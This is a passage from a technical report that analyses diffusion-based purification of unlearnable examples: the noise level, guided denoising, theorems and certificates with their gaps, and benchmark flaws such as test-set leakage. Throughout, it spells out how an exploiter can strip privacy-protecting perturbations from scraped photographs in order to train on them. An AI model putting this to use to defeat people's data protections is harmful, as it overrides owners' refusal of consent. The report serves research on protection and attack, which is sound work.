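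*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why the denoiser can then remove the perturbation. The noise leaves little usable information about the perturbation in the picture, and a model trained only on clean pictures tends to move any input towards clean pictures. In the example, a change of 0.06 is well within the range of the noise the network has learned to remove, and few clean pictures contain such a pattern, so the predicted noise is likely to include it. If this explanation is right, a diffusion model trained on protected pictures should preserve their perturbations. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained one on TAP-protected pictures and tested it against seven protections, and it did worst against TAP.

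### Choosing the noise level

Nie and colleagues proved that protected and clean pictures become statistically more alike as noise increases, but so do pictures of cats and pictures of trucks. The exploiter therefore has to add enough noise to remove the perturbation without destroying the content they want.

Dolatabadi and colleagues ran AVATAR on CIFAR-10 with $t^*$ at 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400, for seven protections and four kinds of network. With too little noise, the perturbations survived and the networks still failed on clean pictures. A lot of noise made the pictures lose meaning, so the networks generalised worse. Setting $t^*$ to 100 worked consistently across the four networks. The researchers tested no value between 0 and 100, so the results don't establish the least noise needed.

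Wang, Hu and colleagues tested a finer range. Their method trains a diffusion model on only 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures. After purification, it also turns some pictures grey at random and adds a little noise, so the table below shows the combined effect of these steps. SEP, in the last column, is a protection similar to TAP that aims its adversarial examples at several saved stages of a network's training.

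| $t^*$ | TAP | AR | EMN | REMN | LSP | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.7 | 88.3 | 77.2 | 78.2 | 82.0 | 55.1 |
| 100 | 86.1 | 87.3 | 82.8 | 82.7 | 84.6 | 82.9 |
| 150 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 80.9 | 82.6 | 79.5 | 84.0 |

No single noise level is best for every protection. TAP and AR pictures need little noise, and each additional step lowers accuracy, while SEP pictures are hardly usable at 50. An exploiter who doesn't know which protection is present has to compromise, but a level of 100 keeps accuracy within two points of the best figure for every protection in the table.

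The amount of noise added by step $t^*$ depends on the noise schedule. Nichol and Dhariwal (2021), in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, found that the linear schedule makes small pictures too noisy too early, and proposed a cosine schedule, which adds noise more gently at both ends. When Dolatabadi and colleagues switched to a diffusion model with a cosine schedule, they had to raise $t^*$ from 100 to 200 to get the same amount of noise. Papers that report the same $t^*$ may therefore have added quite different amounts of noise.

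Larger pictures seem to need more noise. The signal in the worked example grows with the square root of the number of values, so at step 100 a full-budget perturbation has a signal of about 72 standard deviations on a 224 by 224 picture, compared with 10 on CIFAR-10. Nie and colleagues express $t^*$ as a fraction of the whole process. They used 0.1 on CIFAR-10 against a budget of 8/255, 0.15 on ImageNet against 4/255, and 0.4 and 0.5 on high-resolution celebrity portraits against 16/255. Those experiments concern pictures that fool an already trained classifier, where an attacker who knows about the purification can adapt to it, so the numbers do not carry over directly to training sets.

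*NADD* (2026) describes $t^*$ as a key setting and the trade-off between stronger noise and faithful reconstruction as the main limit on existing purification methods.

### Where plain purification fails

Wang, Hu and colleagues use spatial frequency to explain why some perturbations resist noise better than others. A high-frequency pattern changes from one pixel to the next, like grain in a photograph, and a low-frequency pattern changes slowly, like a tint across part of the picture. They gradually added noise to eight kinds of perturbation, and it obscured the high-frequency ones faster than the low-frequency ones. They class TAP and AR as high-frequency, and EMN, REMN and LSP as low-frequency.

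The order in which diffusion models build pictures offers a reason. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) notes that the early, very noisy denoising steps settle a picture's broad structure and the late steps mostly adjust texture. Purification from step 100 runs only the late steps, so it redraws the texture, along with any grainy perturbation, but keeps the protected picture's broad structure. A faint patch of colour can survive as part of that structure.

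Wang, Hu and colleagues' results for purification alone fit this account. With a diffusion model trained on 2,000 pictures, accuracy was 86.6% for TAP and 84.0% for AR, but 27.5% for EMN, 35.7% for REMN and 39.9% for LSP. When they also turned pictures grey at random, EMN rose to 73.2% and LSP to 81.6%, while TAP and AR barely changed. Colour seems to be a particular weakness of purification, and Nie and colleagues had already listed sensitivity to colour as a limitation of diffusion models.

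Two results count against the frequency explanation. First, Dolatabadi and colleagues removed EMN almost completely with plain purification, reaching 91.0%. Their diffusion model was trained on 50,000 pictures instead of 2,000, so a better model may be able to detect a false tint. The amount of noise may also have differed, since Wang, Hu and colleagues trained their model with a cosine schedule, which adds less noise by the same step. Second, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, passed protected pictures through a filter that keeps only the low frequencies and found that existing protections, including LSP, largely stopped working. They conclude the opposite, that the effective signal is in the high frequencies. That is hard to reconcile with LSP's design of single-colour blocks 8 pixels wide, since such a filter should let most of that pattern through. Frequency is a useful working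 explanation for what survives purification, but the measurements do not yet agree.

The size of the perturbation also affects how well these methods work. Dolatabadi and colleagues protected four CIFAR-10 categories with perturbation limits from 4/255 to 32/255 and found that AVATAR did worse as the limit rose, though at 32/255 the perturbation was easy to see. Wang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is weak against protections that filter the whole picture without limiting the size of the change.

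AVATAR is also less effective on larger pictures. On ImageNet-100, where clean training reaches 80.1% accuracy, AVATAR recovered 76.5% for TAP, 72.8% for EMN, 59.9% for LSP and 39.8% for REMN. Dolatabadi and colleagues do not isolate the cause. The signal is stronger across a large picture, which would explain some of the loss, and the diffusion model's poorer fit to varied, detailed photographs may explain more.

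Nie and colleagues name slow speed as the method's other main drawback. The time grows in proportion to $t^*$, which rules out cleaning pictures as a camera captures them. This matters much less to an exploiter, who is preparing a training set and doesn't need to clean pictures in real time.

### Guiding the denoiser back to the picture

Stronger noise can remove more perturbations, but it also damages the picture. Wang, Lyu and colleagues proposed two ways to preserve the picture under stronger noise, both for cleaning adversarial examples, and Jiang and colleagues adapted them to unlearnable examples.

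One approach is to purify several times with moderate noise instead of once with a lot. Each pass can remove some of the perturbation left by the last, and the picture never gets so noisy that the model has to reinvent it. In both groups' experiments, several small passes worked better than one large one. But each pass also changes the picture a little, and Wang, Lyu and colleagues saw accuracy fall again when they made too many.

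The other is guidance, a correction to every reverse step that pulls the picture towards a target. The ideal target would be the clean original, which the exploiter doesn't have. But the protected picture is close to the original by design, so Jiang and colleagues use it as the target. Let $\bar x_t$ be the picture as it stands during denoising and $\tilde x_t$ the protected picture with noise added up to the same step. An ordinary reverse step draws the next picture from a bell curve with mean $\mu_\theta(\bar x_t,t)$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. Jiang and colleagues shift the mean:

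$$\bar x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(\bar x_t,t)+\sigma_t^2(d_1+d_2),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big),$$

$$d_1=-\lambda_1\nabla D_{\text{pixel}}(\bar x_t,\tilde x_t),\qquad d_2=-\lambda_2\nabla D_{\text{perceptual}}(\bar x_t,\tilde x_t).$$

$\nabla$ gives the direction in which a distance grows fastest, so the minus signs point each correction towards the protected picture. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the corrections. The pixel distance is the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values. The perceptual distance compares what a separate, pretrained vision network computes from the two pictures. It approximates human judgement of similarity, since two photographs can differ in many pixels and still look alike.

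The formula comes from treating guidance as a question of probability. Wang, Lyu and colleagues ask how likely the half-denoised picture is to end up near the guiding picture, and assume that this probability falls off exponentially with the distance $D$, as $\exp(-sD)$ for some strength $s$. Taking the logarithm and its gradient gives the shift. (Jiang and colleagues print the exponent without the minus sign, but their final corrections have the right direction.)

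Guidance pulls a picture towards its protected version, so too much of it puts the perturbation back, as Wang, Lyu and colleagues warn. At moderate strength, the squared distance helps because it penalizes large departures much more than small ones. The penalty for straying 40 brightness levels from the protected picture is 25 times the penalty for straying 8. Guidance can therefore stop the model from drawing the wrong ear on a dog while still allowing differences of a few levels, which is the scale of the perturbation.

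The perceptual term is harder to defend on these grounds. Jiang and colleagues reason that people cannot see the perturbation, so it should barely affect a measure of what people see. But their measure is a neural network, and protections such as TAP work by changing what a neural network computes from a picture. Keeping the output close to the protected picture by this measure might therefore preserve part of the perturbation. Their CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this. The guided method gained 6.7 points over AVATAR's published figures on LSP, 3.7 on REMN and 2.1 on EMN, but only 0.1 on TAP. Jiang and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the two methods also used different diffusion models.

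Jiang and colleagues' remaining change is to the diffusion model itself. Because there may be too few similar pictures to train a good model from scratch, they take a model already trained on another large, unprotected collection and fine-tune it, meaning they train it briefly on the similar pictures. The model learns about pictures in general from the large collection and picks up the particulars during fine-tuning.

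They measured what fine-tuning and guidance contribute on data protected with EMN, where a network trained without any countermeasure reached 21.2% on CIFAR-10 and 14.8% on CIFAR-100:

| Diffusion model | Guidance | Training steps | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from nothing | no | 80,000 | 90.6 | 69.0 |
| Fine-tuned | no | 1,000 | 91.4 | 69.3 |
| Fine-tuned | no | 10,000 | 91.9 | 69.7 |
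| Fine-tuned | yes | 10,000 | 93.1 | 70.9 |

Plain purification raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 69 points, and the refinements together added another 2.5, of which guidance accounts for 1.2. Fine-tuning helps more by shortening training than by raising accuracy, since 1,000 steps of it beat 80,000 steps of training from scratch. An exploiter who can download a general diffusion model and collect a few thousand similar pictures already has most of what the attack needs.

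The ablation tests only one protection, which plain purification already handles well with a good diffusion model, so it may understate how much guidance helps against LSP. It does not separate the effect of the pixel term from that of the perceptual term, or either from the effect of the repeated passes. The table gives no spread between runs, but guidance adds 1.2 points on both datasets, which is unlikely to be chance. The similar pictures in these runs were the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test pictures without their labels, and the classifier's accuracy is measured on those same pictures. The diffusion model could pass on some details of them through the cleaned training set, which might slightly inflate the accuracy in all four rows.

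Jiang and colleagues suspect that guidance also lets the method work with less similar outside data. The corrections pull each picture towards the protected one at every step, which may keep a diffusion model on the right subject even when it was trained on quite different pictures. The method worked with such models, but they offered this explanation as a guess and left the proof to others.

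## What theory proves, and what it leaves open

Dolatabadi and colleagues also offer a proof that purification works, and conclude from it that a perturbation cannot both stay invisible and protect the data. The proof doesn't settle the question for real pictures, because it depends on an assumption that no diffusion model satisfies and its guarantee is too loose to exclude any outcome. Researchers who develop protections have published guarantees with similar gaps.

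### The theorem on purification

Let $x$ be a clean picture with $d$ colour values (3,072 for CIFAR-10), scaled to run from −1 to 1, and let $x+\delta$ be its protected version. AVATAR adds noise to the protected picture up to step $t^*$ and denoises it again, which gives the cleaned picture $\bar x_0$. Now suppose the exploiter put the clean picture through the same process, and call the result $\hat x_0$. This picture also differs from $x$, because purification damages clean pictures too. The average squared size of that damage is

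$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat x_0-x\|^2 .$$

The theorem holds for any constant $\mu>0$. It requires the exploiter to choose a step $t^*$ that meets two conditions:

$$t^*\beta_{t^*}\ge 2\ln\frac{4d+2\|\delta\|^2}{\mu\Delta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad t^*\beta_{t^*}\le\frac{\mu\Delta}{4d}.$$

The error of the cleaned picture then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar x_0-x\|^2\ \le\ 2(\mu+1)\Delta .$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the L2 norm, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random noise, and $\beta_{t^*}$ is the noise schedule's value at step $t^*$. The product $t^*\beta_{t^*}$ is a rough measure of the total noise, and the constant $\mu$ sets how loose the guarantee is. With enough noise but not too much, the squared distance from the original picture to a purified protected one is at most $2(\mu+1)$ times the squared distance to a purified clean one. The lower limit on the noise rises with $\|\delta\|$,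 which is the basis for the claim that stronger perturbations need more noise.

### How the proof works

A contraction is a function that always brings two inputs closer together, by at least some fixed factor $\lambda<1$. Each reverse step of a diffusion model combines a fixed function with fresh random noise. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the function is a contraction. They then follow two pictures through the same reverse steps, the noisy clean one and the noisy protected one, and track the gap between them. If $G_t$ is the average squared gap at step $t$, then

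$$G_{t-1}\le\lambda_t^2\,G_t+2d\beta_t,\qquad \lambda_t=\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;\frac{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}.$$

The contraction shrinks the old gap, and the term $2d\beta_t$ allows for the fresh noise, which differs between the two pictures. At the start, the gap consists of the faded perturbation and the difference between two independent draws of noise:

$$G_{t^*}=\bar\alpha_{t^*}\|\delta\|^2+2(1-\bar\alpha_{t^*})d\ \le\ \|\delta\|^2+2d .$$

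Over all the steps, the contraction factors $\lambda_t^2$ multiply to at most $e^{-t^*\beta_{t^*}/2}$, and the fresh noise adds at most $2d\,t^*\beta_{t^*}$. Together these give

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar x_0-\hat x_0\|^2\ \le\ \big(\|\delta\|^2+2d\big)\,e^{-t^*\beta_{t^*}/2}\;+\;2d\,t^*\beta_{t^*}.$$

The lower limit on $t^*\beta_{t^*}$ keeps the starting gap's contribution to at most $\mu\Delta/2$, and the upper limit does the same for the fresh noise, so the total is at most $\mu\Delta$. The theorem then follows from $\|\bar x_0 - x\|^2 \le 2\|\bar x_0 - \hat x_0\|^2 + 2\|\hat x_0 - x\|^2$.

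At a budget of 8/255, the perturbation term $\|\delta\|^2$ is at most $0.004d$, while the noise term beside it is $2d$, about 500 times larger. The proof therefore mostly bounds the difference between two random draws of noise.

### What the contraction lemma assumes

The rate $\lambda_t$ comes from Chung, Sim and Ye (2022), in *Come Closer Diffuse Faster*, who wanted to speed up tasks such as sharpening a low-resolution photograph or filling in a missing patch. They derive it by assuming that the network returns

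$$s_\theta(x_t,t)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid x_0),$$

which is the direction in which the noisy picture $x_t$ becomes more probable, given the particular clean picture $x_0$ behind it. The derivative of this expression is $-1/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$ in every direction and for every picture, and $\lambda_t$ follows at once.

A real network receives only the noisy picture, so it is trained to predict an average over all the clean pictures that could have produced that noisy one, which is the score of $p(x_t)$. A network that met the assumption would in effect already have the clean original. This shows in the formula, where $\bar\alpha_0=1$ makes $\lambda_1=0$, so the last reverse step would erase every difference between the two pictures except the fresh noise. Taken literally, the lemma implies that purification removes any perturbation, even one that turns a photograph of a dog into one of a truck.

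For the score that networks do learn, a standard identity adds a second term to the derivative:

$$\nabla s(x_t,t)=-\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}I+\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_0\mid x_t).$$

The covariance measures how uncertain the clean picture remains once the noisy one is known. Where it is large, a reverse step may not bring pictures closer together. In a simplified case worked out for this report, clean pictures follow a bell curve with variance $v$ along some direction. A small reverse step then shrinks differences in that direction only if $v<(1+\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t$, which is about 2.1 at step 100. Raising all 3,072 values of a picture by 0.1 moves it a squared distance of about 31, so if photographs typically differ this much in overall brightness, $v$ is about 31 and the reverse steps slightly enlarge the difference. Fine grain varies much less in clean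 photographs, so the reverse steps shrink differences in it. This fits the results of Wang, Hu and colleagues, whose small diffusion model removed grainy perturbations but left broad tints behind.

Not every diffusion model contracts automatically, and other work treats contraction as something the designer has to arrange. *Contractive Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2024) sets out a condition on the diffusion coefficients that a model must meet for its reverse process to contract, which would stop errors in the learned score from building up. *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (2026) studies models that generate actions for a controlled system. It analyses a reverse process without fresh noise, where contraction depends on the derivative of the learned network, and adds a training penalty to encourage contraction.

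### The guarantee in numbers

Even if the lemma is granted, the two limits on the noise are hard to satisfy together. The following figures were calculated for this report. With a negligible perturbation, both limits can hold only if

$$2\ln\!\left(\frac{4d}{\mu\Delta}\right)\le\frac{\mu\Delta}{4d},$$

which requires $\mu\Delta$ to be at least about $2.8d$. The guaranteed error $2(\mu+1)\Delta$ is then at least $5.6d$. But two pictures with values between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2 per value, so their squared distance is never more than $4d$. The theorem therefore allows the purified picture to be any picture whatsoever.

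Dolatabadi and colleagues use $t^*=100$, where the product $t^*\beta_{t^*}$ is about 0.21 and the guarantee is even weaker. The table compares it with other distances. The value of $\Delta$ comes from their reconstruction quality of 22.5 decibels.

| Picture compared with the clean original | Squared distance, as a multiple of $d$ |
|---|---|
| Protected picture, budget 8/255 | at most 0.004 |
| Clean picture after purification at step 100 ($\Delta$) | about 0.022 |
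| Plain mid-grey square | at most 1 |
| Any picture at all | at most 4 |
| Theorem's guarantee at its tightest | at most 5.6 |
| Theorem's guarantee at step 100 | at most 7.2 |

The conflict between the limits can be traced to the original result by Chung and colleagues. They require $\mu\le1$, and their upper limit contains a factor $\tau$ that measures how much of the picture the known measurement leaves undetermined. In their tasks part of the answer is known, such as the pixels around a missing patch, so $\tau$ is below 1. Purifying a scraped photograph provides no such measurement, so $\tau=1$ and the two conditions cannot both hold. Dolatabadi and colleagues allow any positive $\mu$, which makes the conditions compatible but the guarantee vacuous.

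A small change to the proof gives a much tighter result. Nothing prevents the two pictures from receiving the same random noise, since the expected error of the purified picture does not depend on how its noise relates to the other picture's. The noise terms then cancel and only the perturbation remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar x_0-\hat x_0\|^2\le\bar\alpha_{t^*}\,e^{-t^*\beta_{t^*}/2}\,\|\delta\|^2 .$$

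At step 100 the factor in front of $\|\delta\|^2$ is about 0.81, and the bound on the total error falls to about $0.05d$. This bound still depends on the contraction lemma. A more basic weakness is that a perturbation with 81% of its squared size keeps 90% of its strength, which could easily be enough for a network to use as a shortcut.

Squared distance is the wrong quantity to bound, because the damage to training depends on whether the remaining error is correlated with the label. The theorem doesn't cover that correlation.

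### The missing term for dissimilar data

The theorem gives almost no information about how similar the exploiter's outside data must be. The contraction rate depends only on the noise schedule, so it is the same whether the diffusion model was trained on faces or trucks. The outside data affects only the score network and, through it, $\Delta$.

$\Delta$ is a poor measure of mismatch because it evidently reflects the quality of the model as well as the similarity of its data. A denoiser that returned every picture unchanged would have $\Delta=0$ and remove nothing. In Dolatabadi and colleagues' measurements at matched noise levels, a diffusion model trained on small ImageNet pictures reconstructed clean CIFAR-10 pictures at 23.7 decibels, better than the 22.5 of the model trained on CIFAR-10 itself. The two models also used different schedules and training methods, so this result does not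 show that ImageNet is the better source.

Arsenyan, Vardanyan and Dalalyan (2025) prove how errors in the network's score estimate affect the distance between the distribution a diffusion model generates and the true one. A useful theorem about purification would need a similar term for the gap between the surrogate distribution and the distribution the protected data came from. It would also have to apply to the purification of a given picture, whereas their result concerns whole distributions.

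### Whether usefulness and protection exclude each other

In their introduction, Dolatabadi and colleagues write that protecting personal data with imperceptible perturbations "is not possible", but after their face experiment they say only that it "might not be possible". The theorem supports neither statement. It gives conditions under which purification is supposed to succeed, but it does not show that purification fails if the exploiter uses less noise.

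Perturbation size also has very little effect on the lower limit on $t^*\beta_{t^*}$. Increasing the budget from 8/255 to 32/255 makes the perturbation plainly visible but raises the limit by only about 0.06, which is about 13 extra steps near step 100 on the linear schedule. If the theorem described the real trade-off, exploiters would need only slightly more noise to remove visible perturbations, so protectors would gain almost nothing from using them.

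The trade-off may well be real. In the paper's experiments, AVATAR did worse as the perturbation limit rose, which is better evidence for the trade-off than the proof. But even though stronger perturbations are harder to remove, it doesn't follow that exploiters can always remove faint ones. An impossibility result would have to cover every pattern within the limit, including patterns nobody has designed yet. One existing pattern, REMN, partly survived purification on ImageNet-100.

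### Certificates for the protector

Low test accuracy shows protectors only that some training runs failed, and the next exploiter may train differently. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) therefore look for a ceiling on accuracy. The ideal ceiling, which they call true learnability, is the highest accuracy on clean pictures that a classifier can reach with any weights a learning method could produce from the protected data. Nobody can search all possible weights, so they guarantee a ceiling only for weights within one region.

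The protector trains a stand-in network with weights $\hat\theta$ on the protected data, then makes many copies and adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to the weights of each. Let $A(\theta)$ be the accuracy on clean pictures of a network with weights $\theta$. The accuracy that a share $q$ of the noisy copies do not exceed is

$$h_q(\theta)=\inf\{t:\Pr[A(\theta+\epsilon)\le t]\ge q\}.$$

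If an exploiter's network belongs to a similar noisy cloud whose centre has moved by some $v$ with $\|v\|\le\eta$, the theorem gives

$$h_q(\hat\theta+v)\le h_{\bar q}(\hat\theta),\qquad \bar q=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\eta/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. Moving the centre of a bell curve a short distance can change the probability of any event only so much, so the protector can allow for the move by using a higher percentile. With $q=0.9$, $\sigma=0.8$ and $\eta=1$, $\bar q$ is 0.994. The ceiling is then the accuracy that about six noisy copies in a thousand exceed, plus a margin for sampling error. Wang, Xue and colleagues sampled 1,000 copies.

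They also built a protection, PUE, that adds weight noise to the EMN procedure so that all networks with weights close to the stand-in network's perform badly. At these settings, its certificate on CIFAR-10 is 13.72%. When they trained the stand-in networks separately on the finished protected data, the certificates were 13.43% for PUE, 13.65% for OPS and 14.33% for EMN, so PUE improves only slightly on the older methods. All their experiments use noise shared across a category, which is the easier kind to undo.

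The guarantee applies to networks drawn at random, but an exploiter's network is trained. Adding noise of 0.8 to each of a ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights moves the network about 2,650 units, by this report's calculation, which makes $\eta=1$ negligible. Wang, Xue and colleagues trained ten networks normally on PUE data and found that their weights differed by about 0.01 each, or about 33 units in total. They argue that the noise distribution therefore covers such networks. It does give them a non-zero probability, but a guarantee about nine draws in ten can still exclude every network that anyone would actually train. Networks perturbed this heavily may also score near chance for reasons unrelated to the protection. Wang, Xue and colleagues acknowledge that too much noise can hide the accurate classifiers they are looking for.

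Their recovery test shows how close those classifiers can be. They trained a network normally on PUE-protected CIFAR-10, where it scored 11.62%, then fine-tuned it on 20% of the clean training set while limiting how far the weights could move. Accuracy rose to 72.37%, compared with 78.55% for EMN, and networks regained most of their accuracy within a distance of 1. This doesn't contradict the certificate, which is centred on a different, specially trained network, but it shows that a network can score low even when others with similar weights score much higher.

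The theorem covers only exploiters whose weights fall inside the certified region, a subset of the paper's "general adversaries", who include almost all real exploiters. An exploiter with outside data can easily train a network whose weights fall outside the region. The theorem concerns weights rather than training methods, so it would formally apply to someone who purified the pictures first, if their network ended up in the region. But the region is centred on a network trained on the unpurified pictures, and purification aims to produce a very different network.

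### Raising the error that no classifier can avoid

Some pictures are ambiguous, and even a perfect classifier would get a share of them wrong. Statisticians call the smallest achievable error the Bayes error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[1-\max_{c}\,p(y=c\mid x)\Big].$$

For each picture, the best possible guess is the most probable category $c$, and the rest of the probability is unavoidable error. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, choose perturbations to raise this error. They estimate each picture's category probabilities by a vote among all the others, weighted towards closer pictures, then adjust the pictures step by step to raise the estimated error while keeping every change within the budget.

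A true guarantee of this kind would hold against purification. Purifying a picture and then classifying it is just another way to classify the protected picture, and no classifier can have a lower error than the Bayes error. Outside data can help an exploiter approach that minimum but not go below it.

However, the proof covers only the estimated Bayes error. It shows that, with small enough steps, the estimate for the perturbed pictures cannot fall below the estimate for the originals, but it doesn't show how much the estimate rises, if at all. The paper also proves that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of pictures $n$ grows, with an error that contains a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\sigma^d}$, where $\sigma$ is now the width of the neighbourhood that votes. For a CIFAR-10 picture, $d$ is 3,072, so at a width of 0.9 the term becomes small only when $n$ exceeds about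 $10^{140}$, ignoring the unstated constant. Wider neighbourhoods avoid this but increase the error's other term, which grows with $\sigma^2$.

A simpler objection is that the perturbed picture has to look normal, so people can still tell that it shows a dog. Human vision is one possible classifier, so the true Bayes error can't be higher than the human error rate. An imperceptible perturbation therefore can't raise the true Bayes error much, however far the estimate rises. Unlearnable pictures also don't need a high Bayes error, since EMN's perturbations make the training pictures easy to classify almost perfectly.

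Zhang, Sun and colleagues consider outside data only as extra training pictures. With half of CIFAR-10 clean and half protected, training on the clean half alone gave 91.16% accuracy. Adding the protected half raised accuracy to 92.51% with earlier protections but lowered it to 69.68% with theirs. Their method therefore works better against someone who trains on everything they scrape. An exploiter who can tell which pictures are protected could leave them out and still get 91.16%, and the theory does not consider attempts to purify them.

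### Information lost inside the network

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, doubt that simple shortcuts explain everything. They found that linear classifiers trained on unlearnable CIFAR-10 still score above 30% on clean pictures, while deep networks can fall to 10%. Their alternative explanation uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. They argue that when protection works, a network's internal features for clean pictures, $g(X)$, share less information with its features for protected ones, $g(X')$.

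Their measurements partly support this. For a ResNet-18, the estimated mutual information was 0.712 on clean data, 0.675 with harmless random noise, 0.640 for EMN and 0.562 for AR. Across ten kinds of noise, the rank correlation between lost information and lost accuracy was 0.78. But the ten include the random noise and their own method, MI-UE, which they designed to minimise mutual information. Without those two, the correlation is 0.57, by this report's calculation from their figures. AR loses more information than TAP but leaves accuracy higher, at 17.4% against 11.2%.

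The main theorem assumes that the features of protected pictures within each category $Y$ are close to a bell curve with covariance $\Sigma_Y$, to within an error $\varepsilon$. It then gives

$$I\big(g(X),g(X')\big)\le\tfrac{k}{2}\ln(2\pi e)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_Y\ln\det\Sigma_Y+H\big(g(X')\mid g(X)\big)+\mathbb{E}_Y\,C_Y\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, $k$ is the number of features, $H$ is the uncertainty about the protected features once the clean ones are known, and $C_Y$ depends on how far the feature density ranges. Packing each category's features tightly together shrinks $\Sigma_Y$ and lowers the ceiling, and MI-UE is built to do this. The result justifies the design without guaranteeing low accuracy. It bounds the information from above, and the authors' theoretical argument linking low information to poor accuracy needs further Gaussian assumptions.

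The account also suggests why an exploiter with outside data can succeed. Zhu and colleagues point out that a linear classifier has no hidden features, so what matters is the information shared by the pictures themselves, which a small perturbation can barely reduce. Most of the reduction happens inside deep networks trained on the protected pictures. The protected picture still contains nearly everything in the original, and the theorem does not rule out recovering it with a diffusion model trained on similar pictures.

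## Benchmark experiments that vary the similar data

Theory gives no figure for how similar the exploiter's outside data must be, so the answer has to come from experiments. The obvious design is to protect one dataset, purify it with diffusion models trained on several other datasets, and compare the classifiers trained on each purified version. Dolatabadi and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both did this, but their headline results come from easier, matched runs, in which the diffusion model was trained on data from the same source as the protected pictures. In one of the papers, it was trained on the originals of those same pictures. In a mismatched run, the diffusion model is trained on data from a different source. In either case, the source of its training data is called the surrogate distribution, or surrogate for short.

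### Diffusion models trained on the originals

AVATAR's main experiments use the best surrogate possible, the clean version of the dataset that carries the protection. For CIFAR-10, Dolatabadi and colleagues downloaded a ready-made diffusion model, and for CIFAR-100 and SVHN they trained their own. They purified each protected dataset once and trained a new ResNet-18 on the result. The average accuracies over five runs, in per cent, were these:

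| Dataset | Clean, unpurified | EMN | REMN | TAP | LSP | AR | NTGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5 | 91.0 | 88.5 | 90.7 | 85.7 | 91.6 | 88.0 |
| SVHN | 96.3 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 93.4 | 83.8 | 94.1 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.0 | 65.7 | 64.9 | 65.0 | 58.5 | 64.5 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.1 | 72.8 | 39.8 | 76.5 | 59.9 | not tested | 71.1 |

None of the protections held on the three small-image datasets. Three other kinds of network gave similar results, with accuracy between 89.7% and 91.3% for EMN on CIFAR-10, for example. But an exploiter who trains on the purified data still gets lower accuracy than with clean data, by 3 to 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 to 17 points on CIFAR-100.

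On ImageNet-100, the diffusion model was a public one trained on all of ImageNet, so its training data included the originals of the protected pictures along with 900 other categories. Even so, all four kinds of network reached only 29.9% to 48.2% accuracy when trained on purified REMN pictures. A shortage of similar data can't explain this. Damage to the pictures can't explain it either, because training on TAP pictures purified with the same diffusion model gave 76.5%. If purification damages all pictures about equally, the damage lowers accuracy by at most 3.5 points here, and nearly all of REMN's remaining effect must come from perturbation that survived. This is the clearest sign in the paper that similar data is sometimes not enough to undo the protection.

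With NTGA, purification lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 74.7% to 71.1%. NTGA had barely worked on this dataset before purification, so an exploiter who purified the images as a precaution would have ended up with a worse model.

An exploiter who had the originals would train on them directly, so these experiments show what purification can do at its best, not what a real exploiter could do. Diffusion models also sometimes memorise training pictures, and a model that has memorised the originals might partly recall them instead of cleaning the protected versions. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested for this on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with a control that used separate subsets. The classifiers did no worse when the diffusion model had trained on none of the protected pictures' originals, so memorisation does not explain why the method works on these datasets.

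This control removes the overlap but keeps the same source. Any two parts of CIFAR-10 look alike, with the same ten categories, picture size and cropping method. To have data that similar, an exploiter would have to collect from the same place as the protector.

### Using the test pictures as outside data

Jiang and colleagues criticised AVATAR for relying on the original training data, and replaced it with the unlabelled test set. That gave them 10,000 pictures for each CIFAR dataset and 26,032 for SVHN, which is a fifth and about a third of what AVATAR had. With guidance and fine-tuning, their method reached higher accuracy than AVATAR's published figures in every comparison they made:

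| Dataset | EMN | REMN | LSP | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.9 | 65.3 | 68.7 | 68.0 |
| SVHN | 94.7 | 89.9 | 93.3 | 94.9 |

As in their ablation, they then measured the classifier's accuracy on the same test pictures. This is a weakness because accuracy on a test set predicts how a model will do on new pictures only if the test set hasn't influenced the training. Here it has, even though the classifier never sees a test picture directly. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025), a study of purifiers that clean pictures before a classifier processes them, describes how a diffusion model pushes unfamiliar pictures towards the closest ones in its training data. If the test set contains a brown dog on a lawn and the protected set contains a similar dog, purification could move the protected picture slightly towards the test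 picture. The purified picture keeps its label, "dog", so the classifier trains on something resembling a test picture with the correct label. Removing the labels from the test set doesn't prevent this, because the protected pictures have their own labels.

People who use the exploiter's model will give it pictures that no diffusion model has trained on, so it may be a little less accurate than it was on the benchmark. The researchers could easily have avoided this problem by training the diffusion model on half of the test set and measuring accuracy on the other half.

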